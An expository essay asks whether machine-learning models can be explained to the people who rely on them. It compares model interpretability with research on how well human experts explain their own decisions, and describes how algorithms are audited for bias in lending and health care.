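# Can machine-learning models be explained to the people who rely on them, and could they be easier to trust than human experts?

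## What does it mean to explain a model, and to whom?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such models to flag tumours on scans, lenders use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and in some countries judges consult them before granting bail. Many of these models are neural networks, and the people who rely on them usually cannot follow how they get from input to output. Researchers call such models opaque, or black boxes, and the field of explainable AI tries to make their outputs understandable. Human experts can be hard to follow too, and some researchers hope that networks will prove easier to examine because anyone with access can copy and re-run them. That hope is difficult to assess without knowing what an explanation is and who wants one.

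### How a network arrives at a score

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing any negative sum with zero. The numbers the units compute are the network's activations. The weights start random. To train a lending network, a developer feeds it the records of past borrowers and compares each output with what the borrower did. An algorithm then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this thousands of times with more records. The developer chooses the architecture, the algorithm and the data, but nobody chooses the weights, so, as Zednik (2019) observed in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the developer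 does not wholly determine how the network solves the problem.

The developer can still print out every weight, but an invented loan model shows why that is not enough to explain a model. It gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or above.

| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 80 | Approved |
| High debt | 70 | Approved |
| Short job history | 75 | Approved |
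| High debt and short job history | 50 | Refused |

Our applicant has both problems, and the lender refuses her. A very small network could produce these four scores with the formula

score = 80 − 10D − 5J − 15 × max(0, D + J − 1)

where D is 1 for an applicant with high debt and 0 for anyone else, and J does the same for a short job history. The last term is a single unit that stays at zero unless both problems are present. The weight that links debt directly to the score is 10. Yet debt costs our applicant 25 points, because without it she would have scored 75, while it costs someone with a long job history only 10. The printed weight is a true fact about the model and a wrong answer to the question of how much her debt mattered.

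A patient reader can work this out with so few numbers. But large networks have millions or billions of weights, and units feed into further units, so the effect of one weight depends on many others. Zednik adds that networks often learn abstract properties of their data that do not correspond neatly to individual weights, in which case examining single weights is the wrong way to find them.

Some philosophers think this framing is muddled. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that networks are already explainable by the ordinary standards of science. If the weights and the input together entail the score, then they explain it, and a long derivation is as much an explanation as a short one. Complexity only prevents people from understanding the explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people can understand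 better. The distinction is useful, but it mostly shifts the difficulty from explanation to understanding. An applicant who receives two million numbers and the rules for combining them has an explanation in this sense but can do nothing with it.

### Sources of opacity, and ways of overcoming it

Arithmetic is only one reason why people cannot see how a model works. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three. A company or government may keep the model secret to protect its property or to stop people from gaming it. People may lack the technical skill to read code. Or the model may be so complex that even a skilled person with full access cannot follow it. Disclosure ends secrecy, and training or help from an expert makes up for missing skill, but only complexity calls for new methods of explanation. If our lender published its formula, an applicant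 who knew the mathematics could check her own score, but one who couldn't read the notation would be no better off.

Opacity is therefore relative to a person. Zednik adopts a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a system is opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. The same model can be opaque to the applicant but transparent to the engineer who maintains it.

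The usual terms for what it would take to understand a model come from Lipton (2018), *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A person can simulate a model if they can take the input and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time, as they can with the loan formula. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. But that meaning can depend on the model's other inputs. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it can be proved to always settle on a single solution. Such proofs exist for linear models but did not exist for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

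These are all ways of understanding the model itself. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a sentence, a picture that highlights part of a scan, or a list of similar past cases. It may be informative without showing how the model works. A model is interpretable by design if people can follow its computation. Researchers disagree sharply over whether high-stakes decisions require such a model.

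A model's type does not determine which of these properties it has. Lipton points out that a linear model with many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020), a survey supported by the British bank NatWest, nonetheless lists multi-layer networks as having none of the three kinds of transparency. It also uses "algorithmic transparency" for how a model reaches its output, whereas Lipton used the term for how a model trains. Usage varies like this throughout the field, so readers learn little from a claim that a model is interpretable unless its author defines the term.

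### Who is asking

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, proposed asking to whom a system is interpretable rather than whether it is, and distinguished six roles people can have in relation to a model. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, distinguish four groups by what people know and what they are trying to do. In plainer words, these are the user, the affected person, the auditor and the developer.

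The user relies on the output to make a decision. A loan officer, for example, knows a lot about lending but little about neural networks, and has to judge, often quickly, whether to accept a model's score for an applicant. Lacking even one basic fact about the score can make this impossible. In Zednik's example, an employee who does not know that an output of 0.794 means high risk cannot make a sensible decision with it.

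The affected person is the one the decision is about, and usually knows little about lending or networks. Our applicant may want to check that the lender had her details right, to contest the refusal, or to find out what would change it. A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the output to change, serves the last purpose well. Her two counterfactuals are that she would have scored 75 with less debt and 70 with a longer job history.

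An auditor, such as a regulator or a compliance officer, looks for patterns across many decisions. Zednik describes a lending model that has come to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. An explanation of a single refusal, however good, would not establish that pattern. The developer wants to repair or improve the model, so they need to know what happens inside it. In our example, that means finding the unit that takes off 15 points when both problems occur, and checking whether the data on past borrowers justify that deduction.

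The categories can overlap. When a model recommends a treatment, Tomsett and colleagues list both the patient and the medical staff as decision-makers, but call this assignment debatable. They also give a role to people whose records were used to train the model, who are more often concerned about privacy than about any particular output.

These interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues mention the lender's fear that an applicant who understands the model will game it, and Lipton shows how this works with ordinary credit scores. A borrower can raise her score by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves her debt ratio but not her ability to repay. An explanation that serves the affected person may therefore make the model less accurate for the user. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, argues that neither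 a transparent model nor a plausible after-the-fact explanation automatically meets the recipient's needs.

### What people expect from an explanation

Most people's expectations of an explanation come from explaining things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and found that everyday answers are contrastive, selective and social.

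Explanations are contrastive because people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid. The right answer depends on that alternative. Suppose our applicant has a sister with the same debt and ten years in her job, whom the lender approved with a score of 70. If the applicant asks why the lender treated them differently, the answer is her job history. If she compares herself with a colleague who started work in the same month, owes very little and scored 75, the answer is her debt, though both answers are true of the same refusal. Contrasts also make explaining easier. *Explainable AI* (2017), which covers the same literature more briefly, notes that the explainer needs to understand only the difference between two cases, not every cause of either.

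Miller reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues that is consistent with this. Participants watched two balls collide near a gate, and eye tracking showed that their gaze followed the path a ball would have taken without the collision. But the experimenters had asked them to work out what would have happened, so the result is better evidence of how people compare an event with its alternative than of how often they do so unprompted.

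In everyday explanations, people pick one or two causes from a very large number. Miller imagines a system that labels a picture as a spider, and a person who asks why it did not choose beetle. The system replies that the animal in the picture has eight legs, while a beetle has six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but one difference is enough to answer the question. However, an explainer who may choose among true causes can choose the convenient one. People also find causes more satisfying than statistics. Our applicant will not be content to hear that borrowers like her often default unless somebody tells her why they do. That reason is hard to get from models of this kind, because they learn correlations, which do not necessarily reflect causes.

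Finally, explanations are social. In a conversation, the explainer fits the answer to what the listener seems to know already. A loan officer would explain a refusal differently to a colleague than to the applicant, and either could ask a further question. A printed refusal letter allows neither the tailoring nor the questions. Miller's evidence is mostly about people explaining things to people, and applying it to models depends on the argument that people ascribe human traits to machines and so expect the same sort of answer from them.

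### Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and reliance

An answer can meet all of these expectations and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore asked researchers to distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose the lender writes to our applicant that it never lends to people with her level of debt. She would probably believe it, but an applicant with the same debt and a longer job history scores 70 and gets the loan, so the letter misdescribes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the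 model's real reasoning.

Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor do better decisions show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they follow the model more often when it is right and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, as a third quality, alongside how faithful and how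 convincing the explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any simplified account can be perfectly faithful, since simplifying loses information, and they would measure faithfulness by degrees.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that trust requires risk. A person trusts a model when they know it could harm their interests but accept that risk because they believe it will behave as it should. The loan officer risks a default, and the applicant risks a refusal she does not deserve. Trust is also specific to something, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment, and a model may deserve it in one respect but not another. Trust is warranted when it comes from the model's actual trustworthiness and unwarranted when it comes from something else, such as a polished interface.

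*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. An officer who distrusts a model may still rely on it because her employer requires her to. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

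The share of correct decisions alone may not show which of these is happening. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that was right in 75% of trials. With one interface, participants followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. About 62% of decisions were correct in the first group and 67% in the second, but the second group did better because it agreed with the model more often, and it was no better at telling good advice from bad. A person may also agree with correct advice because they had already reached the same conclusion alone, so 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had participants make a decision before seeing the advice and then let them revise it.

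## How well can human experts explain their own decisions?

Doctors, judges and loan officers can usually give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may sound plausible without being what led to the decision. Psychologists have tested this much less on experts than on students and shoppers making small choices, because experimenters can control what influences such choices.

### Misreported causes

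The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best and explained why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

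People can also get the direction of an influence wrong. In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either friendly or cold. His looks, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the friendly one found them attractive and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Students in the cold group said that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, but the experiment showed that disliking him had made them find his accent and mannerisms irritating.

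Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some participants a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be useless. All of them said it had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

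Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with those around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. If so, people should explain their own judgements no better than outsiders can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants rated her and said how much each fact had influenced their ratings, while outsiders who had not read the file guessed these influences. For ratings of her intelligence, the participants' accounts correlated .94 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. The participants' correlations were only .14 for her sympathy, .11 for her flexibility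 and −.31 for how much they liked her, and the outsiders did about as badly. However, each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so the low figures are imprecise, and averages cannot show whether some individuals knew what had influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A shopper could also be right that something else mattered more. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the review of earlier research was selective and that the new data did not hold up once demand characteristics (cues about what the experimenter expects) were considered. In one study, for example, the experimenter apologised for a noise during a film and then asked students whether it had affected their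 ratings. More than half said it had lowered at least one, although it had no detectable effect. The apology may well have suggested that answer. Maier's result is harder to dismiss in this way, since admitting to one hint is no more embarrassing than admitting to the other.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The stocking study shows a pattern across a group, but we can't tell whose explanation was wrong, because some shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right wherever it was placed. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a method that could identify individual wrong explanations. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected,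 then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including the swaps they later said they had noticed, the share was at most 26%. They were no better at spotting swaps when the two faces looked very different. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found that people explained their swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others mentioned something about the face originally chosen, so people sometimes still gave their real reason.

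Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account without knowing that it is false. Researchers use the word by analogy for language models that misreport how they reached an answer. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti points out that a person who confabulates, unlike a liar, sincerely offers the story as accurate. Participants might have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it, but Johansson said that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real, according to The Psychologist. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* adds that in later experiments many participants still missed such swaps when researchers took attention, engagement and social effects into account.

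True and false explanations can sound alike, so a listener cannot tell them apart by how they sound. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about explanations of models. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which this similarity makes ordinary explanations suspect too, but the similarity alone does not justify that conclusion. It is less clear how often experts confabulate. Someone who prefers one face to another may have few reasons to remember, while a doctor who orders a biopsy can refer to a scan, a set of notes and years of training.

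### Stockbrokers' stated weights

One way to check an expert's account is to work out from many decisions how much each piece of information mattered, then compare the result with what the expert says. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) did this with two stockbrokers. Broker A listed the 11 factors he needed to know, at a minimum, to recommend a company's stock. Slovic reduced each factor to two values, such as high or low yield. This gave 2,048 possible combinations, so he selected a balanced set of 128 and presented each as an invented company. Both brokers rated the companies from 1 (strong recommendation not to buy) to 9 (strong recommendation to buy). A factor's effect is the difference between a broker's average ratings at its two values.

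| Change in the company | Effect on A's average rating | Effect on B's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term prospects good, not poor | +2.17 | +1.11 |
| Price relative to earnings good, not poor | +1.64 | +1.68 |
| Quarterly earnings rising, not falling | +1.49 | +0.42 |
| Profit margin rising, not falling | +0.36 | +1.40 |
| Yearly earnings rising, not falling | +0.11 | +2.11 |

Slovic then asked each broker to divide 100 points among the factors according to their importance. A's points came very close to the importance that Slovic had calculated from the size of the effects. B's were less accurate. But the result depends on how importance is measured. Suppose that one factor shifts ratings by two points and another by one. Their shares of importance are 67% and 33% if measured by size of effect, but 80% and 20% if measured by the variation they explain, which depends on the squares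 of the effects. When Slovic used a measure of the second kind, neither broker's points matched it. He took this as a reason to prefer the first measure, to the extent that experts should have some insight into their own weighting. This reasoning assumes some of the insight that the comparison was meant to test.

The table also leaves out combinations of factors. The brokers sometimes read one fact differently depending on another, as the loan model does when it takes off extra points for an applicant with both problems. Broker A had given an elaborate rationale for each of his 11 factors, but only six had a statistically significant effect on his ratings by themselves. Four of the others mattered only in combination, and the number of shares a company had issued had no detectable effect. One of those four was yearly earnings. Rising earnings made A keener to buy if the lows in a stock's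 recent price were falling, but less keen if the lows were rising. Slovic showed him a graph of this pattern and asked for the reason. A replied that when both were rising, the stock might have "already made its move" and cost too much. His answer is sensible, but he gave it after seeing the graph, so he may have been remembering his thinking or forming a theory on the spot.

The brokers also disagreed with each other. A had recruited B because he thought they chose stocks in similar ways, but the correlation between their ratings was only .32, which means that one broker's ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other's. Their average ratings were 5.62 for A and 3.96 for B, where 5 was neutral, so A leaned towards buying and B against. Slovic notes that earlier studies in medicine and clinical psychology had also found poor agreement between experts. Each broker could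 still understand his own judgment despite the disagreement. A described himself as an analyst of price charts and B relied on company accounts, and their ratings were consistent with this. But a client who heard one broker's reasons would not learn how much the advice depended on the choice of broker.

The experiment in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* used only two brokers and 128 invented companies, which is a small basis for conclusions about experts. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman themselves called it a methodological illustration because of its limited sample. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a wider review from 1971, which covered mostly clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights people said they gave to different factors and the weights inferred from their judgements. Nisbett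 and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies also found some agreement. They thought experts did better than shoppers because experts are taught what should count, so they can state their weights by recalling the rules. If they are right, an expert's explanation is least reliable when the expert departed from the rules, which is when a patient or an applicant most needs it.

### When people can report their thinking

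Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the people in these studies had been asked the wrong questions, often too late. In their theory, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, but they can only infer what they never attended to. Reports should therefore be accurate when people think aloud as they work, or describe one particular case right after finishing it. They become unreliable when people have to summarise many cases, answer after a delay or say what would have happened in other circumstances. The students who heard a noise during the film, for instance, had never watched it in silence, so they could not work out from memory what difference the noise had made.

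Under better conditions, Ericsson and Simon found that what people said closely matched what they did. In one card-sorting experiment, participants gave reasons consistent with where they had put the card in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In another, they put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. These tasks required people to form a rule and apply it deliberately, so they are more like what a loan officer does with a checklist than what a radiologist does when glancing at a scan.

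Ericsson and Simon's theory also predicts when experts will have little to report. The steps by which people recognise something do not reach short-term memory, and steps repeated many times become automatic. Slovic retells a story about a radiologist, famous for his diagnoses, who was asked why he took a shadow on an X-ray for a tumour that had spread. He answered, "Because it looks like it!" If the theory is right, this may have been an honest and nearly complete report. Practice can make experts better at a task while leaving them with less to say about how they do it, so a trainee who still reasons through each step may explain a routine case better than their teacher.

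*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique of how others have read the stocking study, argues instead that researchers have confused a mental process with its causes. A shopper may know that she compared the fabrics and settled on the last pair without knowing that its position affected her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does not help someone who wants to know what led to a decision about them. If a loan officer is stricter with applications that reach her late in the day, an applicant needs to know that, even if the officer describes her thoughts accurately.

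### Why experts seem easier to understand than algorithms

Experts' accounts of their own decisions can be uncertain, so it is odd that people worry more about the opacity of algorithms. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, suggested that people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. In three online experiments with about 400 people each, participants considered either a human or an algorithm that assessed a defendant's risk of reoffending, judged job applicants from video interviews or diagnosed a disease from MRI scans. Some rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7 straight away, while others first had to explain the process in detail.

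| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants felt they understood human decision-makers much better than algorithms until they tried to explain how each made decisions. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly because people imagine how they would decide and assume that an expert does the same. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess a defendant's risk and told others that ordinary people find it very difficult. Participants rated their understanding of a judge or an algorithm, tried to explain how it was done, and then rated their understanding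 again. Among those told the task was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, participants who first described how they differed from a radiologist overestimated their understanding of the radiologist less, but the exercise made no significant difference for the algorithm.

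These ratings measure people's confidence, not their accuracy. They show that people overestimated how much they could explain. They do not show that judges and algorithms are equally opaque. Even after explaining, participants rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. The ratings also do not settle whether human opacity excuses opaque models.

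People's sense of understanding also affects what they are willing to use. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 participants, who believed they understood doctors' decisions better than those of medical algorithms and were more reluctant to use the algorithms as a result. Short interventions that increased their sense of understanding made them more willing, and a field study of Google advertisements for an app that detects skin cancer found the same effect. But because the interventions worked by increasing people's sense of understanding, a convincing explanation that misrepresented how the algorithm worked might have the same effect.

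An expert's record is a more sensible reason to trust their decisions without understanding them. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, points out that judges have succeeded in long, competitive careers, which suggests that their way of deciding is sound, whatever it is. A good record would support trust in an algorithm in the same way.

### Written reasons, cross-examination, licensing and liability

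Judges in many countries have to publish reasons for important rulings, and experts who testify in court have to answer questions. These checks do not give access to an expert's thinking, but they can reveal other things. Bonezzi and colleagues write that judges, recruiters and physicians have no obligation to explain how they make decisions, which is too sweeping if it means that nobody can demand reasons from them.

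When experts write down their reasons, others can check them. If a loan officer writes that she refused an application because of a short job history, a reviewer can check how long the applicant has worked, whether the lender's policy allows refusal on this ground, and whether the officer approved other people with the same history. Only the last check tests whether the reason influenced her, and it requires records of other decisions. If she waits until the end of the week to write her reasons, she also has to reconstruct them. Both Nisbett and Wilson's theory and Ericsson and Simon's predict that she is then more likely to report what usually justifies a refusal than her actual reason.

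Cross-examination lets an opponent choose the questions. A lawyer can ask a doctor about a test result that the report leaves out, or point out a contradiction with earlier testimony. This works well for exposing weak arguments and some lies, but less well for finding confabulation, because a witness who confabulates believes the account and may give it as confidently as Johansson's participants explained choices they had never made. The lawyer can also ask whether the doctor would have made the same diagnosis without the scan, but the doctor can only infer the answer because that situation never happened.

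A medical licence shows that a doctor has met the profession's requirements for knowledge and training. It gives patients a reason to rely on a doctor whose reasoning they cannot follow, and makes the doctor more likely to know which factors should count. It does not show which factors the doctor relied on in a particular diagnosis, or whether a colleague with the same licence would have agreed.

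Liability lets people challenge an expert's decision after it has harmed them. A patient who sues over a missed tumour can force the hospital to produce its records and have other doctors judge whether the care was acceptable. The threat of a lawsuit also gives experts a reason to be careful, though it may encourage them to record the reasons that are easiest to defend. Some mistakes leave no evidence. When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no repayment record to prove the mistake.

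Unlike these checks, Slovic's method varies the facts systematically to see how the decisions change. It can reveal an influence that the expert has never noticed, but it takes a lot of the expert's time. Broker A spent ten and a half hours rating his 128 companies and Broker B spent about nine, even though each company was described by only 11 facts with two possible values each.

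## Why might a network be easier to examine than a person?

A small model could rate all 2,048 of Slovic's possible companies in moments, and unlike a broker it would not get tired or remember its earlier answers. Researchers who expect networks to become easier to examine than people rely on this difference. Some change a model's inputs and compare its outputs, while others examine the activations inside it that lead to an output.

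### Re-running a decision

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue for examining models from outside. They ask how a court could find out whether a decision that picks people from a pool, as in hiring, lending or bail, was discriminatory. They accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code. But an investigator can inspect the materials that went into it and experiment with its behaviour, neither of which is possible with a person.

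They distinguish two algorithms. The screener takes facts about someone and returns a prediction, such as how likely they are to repay a loan. The trainer produces the screener from past data. Before the trainer can run, people have to choose the past cases, the outcome to predict and the facts that the screener may use. A manager can say he wants "good workers" without deciding what that means, but a developer has to name something measurable. A police force that trains its hiring model on arrests, for example, will hire officers who are good at making arrests rather than ones who get on well with the community. The organisation can store a record of each choice, so an investigator can ask whether it was reasonable. She can also repeat the training from the same materials. If her version predicts much better than the organisation's, the organisation either trained its model badly or tampered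 with it.

An investigator can also test a stored screener on a single case. Suppose our applicant, whom the lender refused with a score of 50, was born abroad and suspects that this counted against her. The investigator enters her details again with a different birthplace. The score is still 50, because the formula uses only debt and job history. A loan officer could only guess how he would have treated her if she had been born elsewhere.

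Courts sometimes want proof of this kind. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer presented statistics showing that courts imposed the death penalty more often when the offender was Black and the victim white. The US Supreme Court rejected his challenge because the statistics did not prove discrimination in his own case. Nobody could have the same jury decide the same case again with a white defendant.

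The unchanged score does not prove that the lender treats applicants born abroad fairly. Suppose that a fifth of applicants have high debt, wherever they were born, that 60% of those born abroad have short job histories, compared with 20% of the others, and that the lender refuses only people with both problems. If the problems occur independently within each group, the lender refuses 12% of applicants born abroad and 4% of the rest, although its model is not given their birthplace. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a model can use one trait as a proxy for another in this way. An investigator can detect the disparity by running the model on every applicant and comparing the refusal rates, but she needs to know where the applicants were born.

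### Tracing a disparity to its source

Once investigators have found a gap between two groups, they need to know where it came from. Kleinberg and colleagues show how to divide it up. In our example, let f be what the lender ideally wants to know, g the outcome it chose to predict, h the best possible prediction of g from the facts it recorded, and t the prediction its trained model actually makes. D stands for the average in the better-off group minus the average in the other. Then

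D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

Everything on the right cancels except D(t), so the equation is always true. It is useful because each bracket isolates one choice. Here are some invented figures for a lender that wants to know who will repay but trains its model to predict who will never pay late.

| Quantity | Born in the country | Born abroad | Gap in points | Source of the increase |
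|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: would repay in full | 88% | 86% | 2 | |
| g: would never pay late | 80% | 72% | 8 | Choice of outcome |
| h: best prediction of g from recorded facts | 81% | 70% | 11 | Choice of inputs |
| t: the model's prediction | 81% | 69% | 12 | Training |

Half of the final gap arises because the lender predicts lateness instead of repayment. Three more points arise because it records job histories, which are shorter among applicants born abroad, but not rent payments, on which they do well. Another point comes from training on too few past borrowers born abroad. The remaining two points would exist even with a perfect model. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute these to structural disadvantage, meaning differences in people's circumstances that exist before anyone applies.

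The first row is the hardest to fill in. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only the people it accepted. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and say researchers have studied it little. An investigator can use the equation to decide where to look, but her figures can only be as accurate as her measure of f.

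### Biased employers and a biased algorithm

Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two studies he co-wrote. For the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which had a distinctively Black name. They faxed the résumés, set up voicemail numbers and waited months for employers to call. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. This showed that employers discriminated on average but did not identify which ones, and Mullainathan says the problem has proved extremely difficult to fix.

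The second study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital with their medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of patients above that percentile would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

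The gap arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'.

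Mullainathan describes this work as the equivalent of asking the algorithm what it would do with hundreds of thousands of patients. The researchers found the fault because they had the inputs, the scores, the objective and the patients' later health. They did not have to work out how the algorithm calculated any individual score. Race was not one of the inputs, so changing it and running the algorithm again would have found nothing, just as changing our applicant's birthplace found nothing.

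The researchers then trained three new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk patients when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

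The hospital's doctors, who decided which patients to enrol, had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. In this case, changing what the algorithm predicted did more to reduce the bias than having people check its output.

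Mullainathan concludes that bias is easier to find and fix in algorithms than in people. The two studies support this, but the researchers had different levels of access. Bertrand and Mullainathan approached employers as strangers, while Obermeyer and colleagues had an unusually complete view of one algorithm. Researchers without such access have to test algorithms covertly too, and Obermeyer and colleagues say that such tests can reveal a disparity but seldom its cause. In *Unabashed Bias*, Omar stresses that the health-care algorithm's bias was hard to trace because the algorithm was a black box. Omar also reports that the manufacturer defended the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and called on hospitals to ensure that underserved patients received good care.

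### Limits of testing from outside

Firms have reasons to withhold the access these methods need. Kleinberg and colleagues note that companies selling models to public agencies fear losing the value of their intellectual property if they reveal how the models work. Operators of search engines and advertising systems retrain their models so often that they may not keep the version that made a particular decision. If our lender has updated its model since refusing our applicant, running her details through the new version won't explain the refusal.

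Kleinberg and colleagues therefore argue that firms should have to store their training data, inputs and objectives. They admit that this could be expensive, but point out that after the 2008 financial crisis the United States required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Mullainathan also calls for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and wrote in 2019 that the country did not yet have proper regulation of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect. Auditors may not always need a firm's whole archive. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of health-care data, describes a method that used the records of 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the three outcomes Obermeyer and colleagues had compared, though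 those records still had to include all three.

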